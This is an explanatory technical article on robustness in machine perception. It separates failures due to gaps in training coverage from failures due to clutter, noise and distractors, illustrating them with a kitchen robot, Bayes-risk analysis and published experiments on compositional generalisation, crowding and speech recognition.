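# Generalising beyond training coverage and coping with clutter in machine perception

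## What are the two kinds of robustness, and how do they differ?

Machine perception is the use of computers to extract information from camera images, sound, radar echoes and other sensor signals. Most current systems learn from examples. Engineers collect inputs labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels. Robustness is, roughly, the ability to keep answering correctly when inputs become difficult. An input can be difficult because it is unlike any of the training examples. It can also be difficult because the target is among distracting objects, behind something else or obscured by noise, which can cause errors even in a system trained on many such scenes.

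Suppose a household robot has to find a mug on a kitchen table. Its training photographs were all taken from head height, half showing bare tables and half crowded ones. From that height, the robot finds the mug when nothing else is on the table. If it crouches until its camera is level with the tabletop, nothing hides the mug, but no training photograph shows this view. If it stands up again and faces the remains of breakfast, with a cereal box in front of the mug's handle, bowls of the same colour around it and steam on the lens, it may miss the mug even though the training photographs include many such breakfasts. If it crouches in front of the breakfast table and fails, the cause could be the unfamiliar view, the crowd of objects, or both.

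In each of these failures the robot reports no mug, but the remedies differ. Adding training photographs taken from a low angle would probably fix the failure with the low view. More photographs of breakfast may do little when the box hides the handle, and moving the robot a step to the left would help more.

### Training, use and coverage

The input can be written as x = g(s, n), where s is the target, meaning the object, sound or property that the system has to perceive. For the robot, s is whether there is a mug and where. Everything else about the scene and the camera is n, and g is the physical process that turns s and n into pixels. A nuisance factor is anything in n that changes the input without changing the right answer, such as camera height or lighting. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes a dataset that varies five nuisance factors: pose, shape, context,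 texture and weather. Whether a factor belongs to s or n depends on the task. Colour is a nuisance factor for a robot that must find any mug, but part of the target for a robot that must fetch the blue one.

Let p(s, n) be the probability distribution from which the training scenes are drawn, and q(s, n) the distribution of scenes the robot meets in use. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe how developers usually split their data at random into training data, from which the network learns, validation data, which they use to choose among settings, and test data, which they hold back to estimate the error at the end. All three parts come from p, so the test score estimates performance on new scenes from p. How well it predicts performance in the kitchen depends on the difference between p and q, which is called a distribution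 shift.

Coverage is the part of the space of possible inputs that the training data sample densely enough to learn from. An input is out of coverage if it comes from a region where examples are sparse or absent. A coverage gap exists wherever q has weight and p has little or none, as with the view from a crouch. A distribution shift doesn't always create a gap. If the household starts drinking coffee in the evening, evening scenes become more frequent than they were in training, but a robot that learned evening light thoroughly will perform just as well on them. A gap can also exist without a shift, because p may be spread so thinly over unusual scenes that no finite collection of photographs has an example near each of them.

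Clutter is scene content that is irrelevant to the task and interferes with perceiving what is relevant. Its definition does not depend on p or q, so clutter can cause errors even when q = p. The cereal box stands in front of the handle whether or not the training photographs contained cereal boxes. A distractor is an irrelevant object or cue that competes with the target for the system's response, such as a bowl of the same colour as the mug. Noise, or corruption, such as steam on the lens, blur or sensor grain, degrades the signal itself without adding a new object or meaning. Noise is not strictly part of the scene's content, but it belongs with clutter in this division because it also weakens the evidence for s.

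Freiesleben and Grote likewise hold that robustness can be a concern even when training and deployment conditions are identical. They have other cases in mind, mainly unrepresentative samples and networks that rely on accidental cues, but the point also applies to the breakfast table.

### Bayes risk and excess risk

The difference between the two kinds of failure becomes sharper if one asks how well the best possible system could do. Choose a loss ℓ that scores an answer against the truth. The risk of a predictor f at an image x is its average loss over all the scenes that could have produced that image, R(f, x) = E[ℓ(s, f(x)) | x]. Some predictor makes this as small as it can be, and the value it reaches, A(x), is the Bayes risk at x. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define the excess risk ER(f, x) as whatever a given predictor adds to that floor:

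R(f, x) = A(x) + ER(f, x)

Suppose the robot must estimate the distance to the mug, and the loss is the squared error. If the distances compatible with image x have mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))². The variance is the Bayes risk, the uncertainty that remains given the image, however good the predictor is. The second term is the excess risk, which better training could remove. Writers on uncertainty call the irreducible part aleatoric and the reducible part epistemic, and *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) equates these with Bayes risk and excess risk, respectively.

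A(x) does not depend on the training data, so a coverage gap does not change the Bayes risk. If q is fixed, adding a thousand photographs taken from a crouch to the training set, or removing them, leaves the Bayes risk in use the same. A low view may be less informative, for instance if it hides the opening that distinguishes a mug from a jar. The missing evidence then raises the Bayes risk, whether or not the training set included low views.

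Excess risk is another matter. Training lowers an average over p, and images to which p gives no weight contribute nothing to that average. Two networks can agree on every photograph from head height, earn identical test scores, and disagree on every photograph from a crouch. Where p has a little weight, some control remains. As long as a given image calls for the same answer in training as in use, the average excess risk in use is

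E_q[ER] = E_p[(q/p) · ER]

and it can exceed the average in training by a factor as large as the greatest ratio of q to p. Say that low views make up one training image in a thousand and every image in use. An excess error rate of 0.1 per cent over the training distribution is then compatible with a robot that gets every single low view wrong. It is also compatible with one that gets them all right. Uncontrolled does not mean large, and a network may cope with a new view thanks to its architecture or to something it learned elsewhere. The test score just gives no assurance of it.

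Noise and occlusion, by contrast, can raise the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve. Let V be a clear image, and let U be a degraded version made from V without further access to s, for example by blurring it or pasting a box over it. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove that the Bayes risk of inferring s from U is at least as large as that of inferring it from V. Anyone who has the clear image can degrade it and apply the best rule for degraded images, so the best rule for clear images must do at least as well. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives the same argument in terms of the strategies available to an observer, and traces the result to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

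The two sides of the inequality can be equal, as when a box covers only a patch of bare table. But suppose that mugs and tins are equally common, that only the handle tells them apart, and that a box covers the place where a handle would be in half of all images. In those images the best possible guess is wrong half the time, so the Bayes error is 25 per cent overall, and no amount of training data will reduce it. To do better, the robot has to obtain a different x by moving its head or the box. If it can do neither, it may do best to give no answer. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that abstaining is the appropriate response to irreducible risk, since a predictor that is already optimal cannot be improved.

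The proviso about access to s also matters. If cereal boxes tended to stand next to mugs, a box would be evidence of a mug, and an image with a box might have a lower Bayes risk than one without. The box would then be useful context, and to that extent not clutter, which is irrelevant by definition.

Bowls that stand well clear of the mug hide none of it. An ideal observer could erase them from the image to recover the view without them, and could equally well add them to that view. Xu and Raginsky's inequality then applies in both directions, so the Bayes risk must be the same with and without the bowls. (If a tin looks so like the mug that no observer could tell them apart in the image, this condition fails and the Bayes risk rises.) Distractors that can be erased in this way instead raise the excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues trace the excess to two sources: the set of functions that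 the network can represent may not include the best predictor, and training has only finite data and computation with which to find a good one. A crude rule, such as reporting whatever sticks up from the surface, is enough on a bare table, but on a crowded one the predictor has to separate the objects, test each of them and discard most. That function is more complicated, so it is harder to learn and takes more computation.

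Bayes risk does not reflect how much data or computation a system needs. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) applies the same inequality to the features that a vision system computes from an image, and it follows that no preprocessing can lower the Bayes risk. In principle, then, a vision system gains nothing by first isolating the mug from the bowls, though it may gain a great deal in practice because a real network has limited data and computing power. Van Rooyen leaves such computational limits to future work.

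### Where the two overlap

Objects on a table can combine in far more ways than any training set can show. The robot may have seen the box, bowls and mug many times but never in a particular arrangement, which makes that scene both cluttered and outside training coverage. To interpret such a scene, the robot needs compositional generalisation, the ability to deal correctly with new combinations of factors whose individual values all occurred in training. Noise can also fall outside coverage. Steam of a density absent from the training photographs removes evidence, which raises the Bayes risk, and also presents the network with unfamiliar pixels, which leaves the excess risk uncontrolled.

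The robot that crouches before the breakfast table faces both a new view and clutter. The equation R = A + ER holds for every image, but the excess risk (ER) can be larger or smaller than the sum of what the low view and the clutter each cause separately. Objects also overlap more when seen from low down, so the new view makes the occlusion worse.

Experimenters can design tests that separate the two kinds of robustness. *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023) concerns visual question answering, in which a system answers written questions about a picture. In one of its tests, the picture contains a single object with a combination of attributes that never occurred in training, such as a rubber cylinder, and the question is only whether an object with those attributes is present. Clutter therefore cannot explain a wrong answer.

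### Other ways of dividing the field

The division into coverage and clutter organises a scattered literature, but it is not a standard taxonomy, and "out-of-coverage" is not an established term. Papers refer instead to out-of-support inputs, extrapolation or unseen combinations. Extrapolation means answering for inputs beyond the range of the training examples, while interpolation means answering for inputs between them. Madan, Henry and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* for pairings of object and viewpoint that did not occur in training.

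That last word is the most common and the vaguest. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, groups viewpoint, background, clutter, lighting and blur under out-of-distribution generalisation, then argues that the boundary is arbitrary because every image outside the training set is out of distribution for the classifier. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) groups changes of viewpoint with noise and puts weather under distribution shift. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, use "corruption" for any modification of a learning problem, including shifts, and complain that different works give the same model of corruption different names. Spratling's objection also applies to coverage, but with less force, because coverage is a matter of degree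 and concerns the factors of a scene, whereas his sharpest example concerns pixels: two views of one object may have very little in common pixel by pixel and still be easy to recognise as the same thing. But someone has to choose which factors to count, and how densely the training data must cover them depends on the learner.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) has the closest published formulation to x = g(s, n). It describes an image by its attributes, one of which is the label and the rest nuisances, and assumes that the process that turns attributes into images stays the same while the frequencies of the attributes change. If the images show coloured shapes, an unseen data shift means that red has probability zero in training but not in the test. Under low-data drift, training includes only a handful of red shapes. Under a spurious correlation,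 colour is tied to shape in training but not in the test. All three are differences between p and q, so none of them describes the difficulty of a crowded breakfast table when the tables in training were just as crowded.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) comes close to the division used here but has the same limit. It splits a drop in performance into three parts, due to an increase in inputs that were hard but frequent in training, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and inputs that were infrequent or unseen in training. The third part is a coverage gap, and crowded tables would often count among the hard but frequent inputs. But if crowded tables are exactly as common in use as in training, performance does not drop and all three parts are zero, even though the robot still cannot find the mug on a crowded table.

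Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, found few formal definitions in the 53 studies they analysed and proposed a causal one. In their diagram, the task separates the concepts of interest from distractor concepts and from appearance factors such as weather, a sensor captures the resulting scene, and a further rendering step, such as compression, may alter the image. These elements fit s, n and g well, but they draw the boundary between the two kinds of problem differently. They define non-adversarial robustness, which excludes perturbations designed to fool the network, as good performance on improbable samples from an unchanged distribution, whereas a distribution shift is a true change in that distribution. For a system that reads street signs, a freak snowfall is an improbable sample and a move to another country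 is a shift. By this standard, a rare camera angle and a rare fog pose the same kind of problem, while a table that is crowded every morning poses no robustness problem, because nothing about it is improbable. Their scheme avoids Bayes risk, which nobody can calculate for a real kitchen, but it relies on probabilities that, as they acknowledge, are also unknown in most situations.

In *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*, Omran and Schiele (2022) propose a more specific requirement: robust behaviour should transfer across familiar classes of object, so that a network does not have to learn it afresh for each one. Their "systematic robustness" setting therefore leaves certain combinations of class and attribute out of training. A robot trained on blurred plates and sharp mugs, for example, should recognise a blurred mug. In terms of x = g(s, n), p covers every value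 of s and every value of n but not every pair, so this is a proposal about coverage. However, the attributes include image corruptions, so a failure on the blurred mug may also be partly due to lost evidence. A companion abstract, *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation through the Appropriate Lens?*, goes further and recommends studying how models behave instead of focusing on the statistics of training and test distributions. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that considers only p and q, because counting the photographs taken from a crouch does not show whether the network has learned to disregard camera height.

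## Why does perception fail where training data are sparse?

A good test score gives no assurance about the view from a crouch. Some assurance can come instead from a limit on how fast answers change from one input to the next. Suppose that the true function f\* changes by at most L\* for each unit of distance between two inputs, and the learned function f by at most L. Mathematicians call L\* and L Lipschitz constants. Let xᵢ be the training example nearest to a new input x, at distance d. Between x and xᵢ the network's answer can move by at most Ld and the true answer by at most L\*d, and at xᵢ itself the two differ by whatever error training left there. Therefore

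|f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)| + (L + L\*)d

If only the camera height varies for the robot that estimates its distance from the mug, moving the camera by 1 cm changes the true distance by at most 1 cm, so L\* = 1. Suppose L = 2 and the error on the nearest training photograph is 1 cm. At a height 2 cm from that photograph's, the estimate is off by at most 7 cm. If the robot crouches 70 cm below the lowest height in training, the bound rises to 211 cm, which is too loose to be useful for a mug on a kitchen table.

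The bound only limits how large the error can be, so the robot may still judge the distance well from that lower position. The bound does not apply near a boundary between two labels, because the true answer jumps there and no finite L\* exists. It also depends on how the distance between images is measured, which the example does by a factor of the scene rather than by pixels.

### The price of keeping examples close

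The number of training examples required to keep d small everywhere grows exponentially with the number of factors that vary between scenes. Suppose m factors describe each scene, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every possible scene must have a training example within 0.05 of it in every factor. Each example covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so filling the space takes at least 10ᵐ examples. That is ten examples for one factor, 100,000 for five (such as camera height, camera distance, lighting, and the mug's colour and orientation), and a million for six. These figures assume perfectly placed examples. If the scenes are random instead, with each of the 100,000 cubes equally likely, it takes about 1.2 million photographs on average to get at least one in every cube.

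Some real scenes are far more likely than others. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They used a matrix to record which nouns and adjectives occur together in the captions. Even with 400 million examples and only two factors, most cells are empty, and plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple" occur rarely or never. The images probably cover more combinations than the matrix suggests, since people seldom write down what is obvious from the picture.

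If examples are scarce, it should matter where they lie. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, tested this on a task with a single controlled factor. They trained convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, to estimate the height of one marked bar in a bar chart as a fraction of another. They divided the possible ratios, from 0.06 to 0.99, into 94 narrow bins, set aside 19 for testing and 19 for validation, and picked 28 of the remaining 56 for training. For one group of networks, they picked the bins at random. For another, they aimed for coverage, starting with the smallest and largest available ratios and then repeatedly adding the bin farthest from all those already chosen. For a third, they picked bins as far from the test bins as possible, and for a fourth, they used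 the 28 smallest ratios.

With 28 bins, random and coverage sampling both gave a mean absolute error of about 0.011, and keeping the training bins away from the test bins raised it only to 0.013. Networks trained only on small ratios had an error of 0.008 within their range, but beyond it their errors grew almost in a straight line, as the ceiling (L + L\*)d does. When the researchers cut the number of training bins to three, the error was 0.146 for random sampling and 0.073 for coverage sampling.

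Across 80 training runs, the mean error correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.98) with the average distance from a test ratio to the nearest training ratio. The correlation was 0.94 when the researchers sampled bar heights instead of ratios, and 0.97 in two further tasks, counting cells in simulated microscope images and counting nodes in network diagrams. Each data point is an average over a whole run, so these correlations don't show that distance predicts the error on a particular image. Part of the advantage of coverage sampling must also come from taking the extremes first, which leaves few test values outside the training range. The method also requires knowing in advance which factor matters and how far it extends, which is easy for bar charts, but nobody has a list of such factors and their ranges for kitchen scenes.

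### New combinations of familiar values

A network that needed an example near every combination could never keep up with the count above. The way out is compositional generalisation, and Uselis and colleagues designed an experiment to find out when ordinary networks achieve it. They chose two factors, such as digit and colour, with n values each. The training set contains exactly k partners for every value, nk combinations in all, and the test set contains the other n(n − k). Value i of one factor goes with values i, i + 1 and so on of the other, wrapping round at the end. Within each combination the images differ in further respects, such as position or background. (Madan and colleagues had earlier held out pairings of object and viewpoint in much the same way.)

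Each individual value is equally common in training, so an unfamiliar value cannot explain a failure. The scenes show one object each, which largely rules out clutter as a cause. The researchers also favoured the networks by saving each one at the point in training where it did best on the test combinations, so the results, if anything, understate the failures.

With n = 3 and k = 2, a standard convolutional network (ResNet-50) was almost always right on the combinations it had seen. On unseen combinations, its accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. This is worse than guessing, which would be right one time in three, and suggests that the network had learned which digit each colour rules out. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor, such as the orientation of abstract shapes (3 per cent) or the hue of rendered objects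 (17 per cent).

More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, from 7,500 images to 30,000 for some datasets and up to 120,000 for others, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on seen ones. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because when k = 1 every 3 is red and every 7 is green. A network that identifies the digit by its colour therefore makes no mistakes in training, and adding more red 3s cannot correct it. However, more images also did not help on a set of photographs of real objects with n = 3 and k = 2, where colour alone no longer determines the answer.

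With the training set held at 60,000 coloured digits, accuracy on unseen pairings of digit and colour rose from 66.0 per cent when each digit appeared in four of ten colours to 95.1 per cent when it appeared in eight.

The features inside the networks passed through three phases as the share of combinations in training rose. Up to about 10 per cent, the features barely distinguished the values. The researchers fitted a new linear classifier to them, using examples of every combination, and it got less than 80 per cent right. The networks' own answers on unseen combinations were no better than chance. Between roughly 25 and 75 per cent, the new classifier reached 100 per cent, so the features contained the information, but the networks were right on only 60 to 80 per cent of unseen combinations. Above 75 per cent, the features became additive, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90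 per cent for most of the datasets.

"Additive" has an exact meaning here. A network turns each image into a vector u, a long list of numbers. Its representation is linearly factored if the vector for every combination is the sum of one vector per value, for example

u(mug, red) = u(mug) + u(red)

Going from a red mug to a red bowl then changes the vector in exactly the same way as going from a blue mug to a blue bowl. A linear classifier that separates red mugs from red bowls can therefore also separate blue mugs from blue bowls. In the third phase, sums of this kind reproduced more than 80 per cent of the variation in the features, and the vectors for one factor were nearly perpendicular to those for the other.

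Additivity and accuracy both rose as coverage increased, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Uselis also co-wrote *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), which makes the stronger claim in its title that the structure is necessary.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is linearly factored, k = 2 is enough to classify every unseen combination correctly, however large n is. A small grid shows how. Take four objects and four colours, and follow a single coordinate of the vectors. The numbers are invented, and each is the sum of a value for the object and a value for the colour:

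| | Red | Blue | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 4 | ? | ? |
| Bowl | ? | 7 | 9 | ? |
| Jug | ? | ? | 7 | 3 |
| Tin | 6 | ? | ? | 7 |

The entry for the unseen green mug follows from three known entries. The bowl's entry rises by 2 from blue (7) to green (9). Under additivity the mug's entry must rise by the same amount, so the green mug's entry is 4 + 9 − 7 = 6. The white mug's entry takes one more step, through the jug, and similar steps fill the rest of the grid.

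There are 2n unknown object and colour values, here eight, but one is redundant because adding 5 to every object value and subtracting 5 from every colour value leaves all the sums the same. That leaves 2n − 1 free parameters, so seven entries can determine all sixteen in this grid. With ten values per factor, 19 combinations could determine all 100.

The published proof wrongly describes the 2n observed sums as 2n independent equations. Alternately adding and subtracting the eight known entries around the loop gives 1 − 4 + 7 − 9 + 7 − 3 + 7 − 6 = 0. The total is zero for any additive grid, so any one entry can be calculated from the other seven, and the equations have rank 2n − 1. The result still holds because, elsewhere in the proof, the researchers centre the vectors so that those of each factor add up to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

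Two partners per value are not enough in every arrangement, which matters when choosing training data. Suppose mugs and bowls occur only in red and blue, and jugs and tins only in green and white. Every value still has two partners and there are still eight known entries, but no chain of known entries links mug to green. One could raise the numbers for mug, bowl, green and white by 5 and lower those for red, blue, jug and tin by 5. The eight known sums and the zero totals would not change, but the prediction for a green mug would rise by 10. The pattern must therefore be connected, meaning that combinations in the training set link every value to every other, directly or through other values. The wrap-around pattern in the experiments is connected, so the theorem holds there.

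Studies of other kinds of task have found similar conditions. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) shows that, when parts are drawn from sets A and B, the number of examples needed can grow as |A| + |B| while the number of combinations grows as |A| · |B|. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies sequences with a two-step structure and finds that determining which unseen inputs a learner can answer is similar to determining which parts of a graph built from the training data are connected.

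The condition also depends on how the parts combine into an image. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) gives the example of a picture containing two small figures, one of which can cover the other. If the training pictures always put them in similar places, the figure in front hides most of the one behind. This occlusion leaves a gap in the training coverage, so no learner can work out what the hidden figure looks like.

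The theorem assumes that the representation is already additive, but the networks in the experiments became strongly additive only after they had seen more than three quarters of the combinations. The researchers found only partial additive structure in large pretrained networks. The theorem also requires the vectors for different values to point in independent directions, which is impossible when there are more values than the representation has dimensions. In principle, then, a network can generalise to the empty cells in the LAION matrix if the filled ones link up, but in practice networks have needed far more combinations than the minimum.

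### Just outside the range

A red mug in a new place is a new combination of familiar values, whereas the low camera angle is itself a new value, beyond anything in training. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how far beyond their training values diffusion models can generalise. These models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. They do not recognise images, so the results bear on perception only by analogy, but the experiment controls training coverage exactly. The model receives a number, such as a radius, and has to draw a circle of that size, which a simple program then measures.

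The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third and fourth columns come from the main experiment, in which the models scored 100 per cent on the values they had trained on.

| Skill | Values in training | New values within the range | Values outside the range | Outside, 10,000 images | Outside, 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
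| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4 | 29.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100.0 | 68.0 | 81.2 | 64.2 |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | none possible | 52.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment, so they are comparable only with each other. That experiment used test values closer to the training range for size and position, and a harder layout for count. On that layout, the model drew the correct count only 54.7 per cent of the time, even for counts it had trained on. None of the changes from 10,000 to 80,000 images exceeds the variation between runs.

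Accuracy falls steeply outside the training range. The model drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels, 4 beyond the range, and incorrectly from 27. For position, accuracy was 49 per cent at 4.6 pixels outside the range and 11 per cent at 5.8. The limit on radius moved with the training data, so large circles are not inherently hard to draw. A model trained on radii of 11 to 26 pixels succeeded up to at least 32, while one trained on 9 to 16 succeeded only up to 18.

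An unfamiliar value of one factor could also reduce accuracy on another. In models that controlled both position and size, requesting a position outside the training range cut accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100 per cent to 8.9 per cent. Similarly, when a robot crouches and its camera sits at an unfamiliar height, it might misjudge something unrelated to that height.

Sethi and colleagues also repeated the comparison between adding images and adding combinations, using four shapes and eight colours. With the number of images fixed, accuracy on unseen pairings rose as the training set covered more of the possible pairings. Adding images of the same pairings did not consistently improve it. In a variant with about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40 per cent when each shape came in two colours on average and 100 per cent when it came in six or more. Two partners per value, the number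 in the theorem, were again too few for a network that had to find the additive structure by itself.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, offer a mathematical account of such failures. They start from a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 for models that learn by gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If Θ₀ stands for the parameters at the start and Θ_T for those at the end, then

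f(x, Θ_T) = f(x, Θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) · (∂ℓ/∂f)(xₙ) dt

The sum runs over the N training examples and the integral over the course of training. The factor ∂ℓ/∂f reflects the network's current error on example xₙ. The factor K_t(x, xₙ) is the inner product of the network's gradients at x and xₙ with respect to its parameters. It is large if a parameter change that alters the answer at xₙ also alters the answer at x. K_t is therefore a kind of similarity between x and xₙ, and each training example changes the answer at x in proportion to it. If K_t is close to zero for every example, training hardly affects the answer at x, and the network returns roughly what it did with its random starting parameters.

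The network partly creates this similarity as it learns, so it is not the same as closeness in pixels or any other raw measure. Guo and colleagues trained a network on a square wave, which jumps between two values, and found that inputs on either side of a jump were neighbours on the line but far apart as measured by K_t. It is therefore hard to say in advance where coverage ends.

The simplest example from Guo and colleagues is a network of six units, each of which contributes a·max(0, x − b) to the answer. The network has to learn the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If all the thresholds b start at 1, every unit is active on part of the data, and training adjusts them all. They then moved one threshold to 2, so that unit outputs zero on every training example and training never adjusts it. For inputs above 2, the unit becomes active with its starting weight a unchanged.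 If that weight were 1, the unit would add 1 to the answer at x = 3, however well the network fitted the data. The researchers chose this threshold by hand and the network is tiny, but some of the many units in a large network may also become active only for inputs unlike those in training.

### Silent errors and rare conditions

The network computes an answer for every input and adds untrained terms to the sum in the same way as trained ones, so its output does not indicate when an input lies outside the training range. Accuracy within the range also does not show how accurate the network will be outside it. Sethi and colleagues trained their rotation model ten times on the same images, changing only the random seed. Within the training range, the ten runs were practically identical, with average errors between 0.24° and 0.37°. Outside it, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors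 of 8° to 15°, and three had errors of 43° to 59°.

Networks can outperform people at a task and still depend on training coverage. When Jiang and colleagues varied bar heights, networks trained on a representative set had about a third of the error of human participants, but networks trained only on the shorter bars did worse than people.

Mistakes often do the most harm where training data are sparse. Suppose one scene in a thousand is rare, and an error there does a thousand times as much harm as an error elsewhere. If the error rate were the same everywhere, the rare scenes would account for about half of the expected harm. But failing on all of them would barely lower the test score, as with the robot's low views.

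In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system had encountered both pedestrians and stretches of road without a crosswalk, but its developers had not provided for the two together. The investigators traced this gap to the design of the software and not specifically to its training images. The software also did not treat the changing labels as a sign that something was wrong. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement,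 and it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

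## Why does clutter defeat a system that recognises the object alone?

Clutter can make the kitchen robot miss a mug in three ways, even when its training photographs include many breakfast scenes. It can degrade the evidence, as when steam or a box hides the details that distinguish a mug from a tin. It can cause mixing, in which the network blends the mug's features with those of the bowl beside it. It can also cause competition, in which the network mistakes the bowl for the mug.

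### Degraded evidence

Suppose again that mugs and tins are equally common and differ only in the handle, which brightens each of k pixels by an amount δ. The camera adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel independently. The best possible rule adds up the k pixels, measured relative to the background, and reports a mug if the total exceeds kδ/2, halfway between the average totals for a tin and a mug. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√k, so the probability of a wrong answer is

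Φ(−δ√k / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With 16 pixels and δ = σ, the error is Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent. Doubling the noise raises it to 15.9 per cent. A box that covers 12 of the 16 pixels has the same effect, because four pixels remain visible and √4 is half of √16. These are Bayes errors, so more training cannot reduce them. Blur spreads the light from each point over its neighbours, which lowers the contrast of fine details such as a thin handle. Software could largely undo a known blur in a noiseless image, but in a real image noise hides the weakened detail.

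Real systems often lose more accuracy than the missing evidence explains. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) mixed 40 spoken Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At a signal-to-noise ratio of +10 decibels (dB), the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. As the ratio fell from +10 to −10 dB, the word error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, rose from 6 to 45 per cent. The rate for ten blind listeners, who could replay each sentence as often as they liked, rose from 2 to 15 per cent. The Bayes risk can be no higher than the listeners' error rate, so missing evidence accounts for at most a third of Whisper's errors at −10 dB. The absolute error rates are less certain than this ratio because, for both Whisper and the blind listeners, Aldholmi's separate rates for commands and questions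 add up to the overall rate, when they should average to it.

A system can also discard evidence that its sensor captured. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared eleven dictation systems on ordinary speech and on whispers, which lack the vibration of the voice. Systems from Zoom and OpenAI had error rates of 7.4 and 7.3 per cent on ordinary speech in a quiet room, but 34.7 and 8.8 per cent on whispers. Zoom's system did worse mainly because it left words out. The whispered test had only 16 messages from one speaker, but recordings of 107 speakers showed a similar split: four systems lost 7 to 31 per cent of whispered words, and six others lost less than 2 per cent. In another test, they ran OpenAI's Whisper behind a filter that deletes apparent silence, and its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1 to 51.4 per cent because it could not recover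 words that the filter had removed.

### Mixing

A convolutional network computes features, such as how closely each patch of an image resembles a curve or a straight line. Many such networks then apply pooling, which replaces the responses across a region with a single number, often the largest. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to exact position, so it can still recognise a digit that has moved by a few pixels. But it also discards each response's position within the region.

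Suppose a 0 produces responses of 0.9 for curves and 0.1 for straight lines, and a 1 produces 0.1 and 0.8. If both digits fall within one pooling region, keeping the larger response for each feature gives 0.9 and 0.8. These values match neither digit, but they would fit a 6, which has both a loop and a stroke. Every pixel of the 0 is still visible, so an ideal observer would make no mistake, but the network has discarded the information needed to identify the digit.

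A similar effect occurs in people. A letter at the edge of vision becomes hard to identify when other letters stand close to it, even though none covers it. Psychologists call this crowding and the neighbouring objects flankers. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, looked for the effect in small convolutional networks. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten even digits, each 120 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide, and then placed odd digits or letters beside these digits.

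When the networks had trained only on isolated digits, accuracy fell as flankers came closer, and two flankers reduced it at least as much as one. Characters from unfamiliar alphabets interfered slightly less than odd digits, as expected if similar shapes trigger the same features. But printed letters in decorative typefaces interfered most, although they look less like handwritten digits. Volokitin and colleagues attributed this to the letters' many edges and greater area of white pixels, about 40 per cent against 20 per cent for the digits. A flanker can therefore interfere just by triggering many features strongly.

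The researchers also varied the amount and timing of pooling. One design, which processes the image at eleven scales, showed more crowding when it combined the scales after the first layer than when it combined them at the end. Yet among the plain networks, the one with the least pooling was worst at recognising isolated digits. Pooling thus helped the networks tolerate shifts but risked mixing a digit's features with those of its neighbours. Low resolution may also have contributed to the errors, because the images given to the plain networks were shrunk to 60 pixels across, leaving each digit less than four pixels wide.

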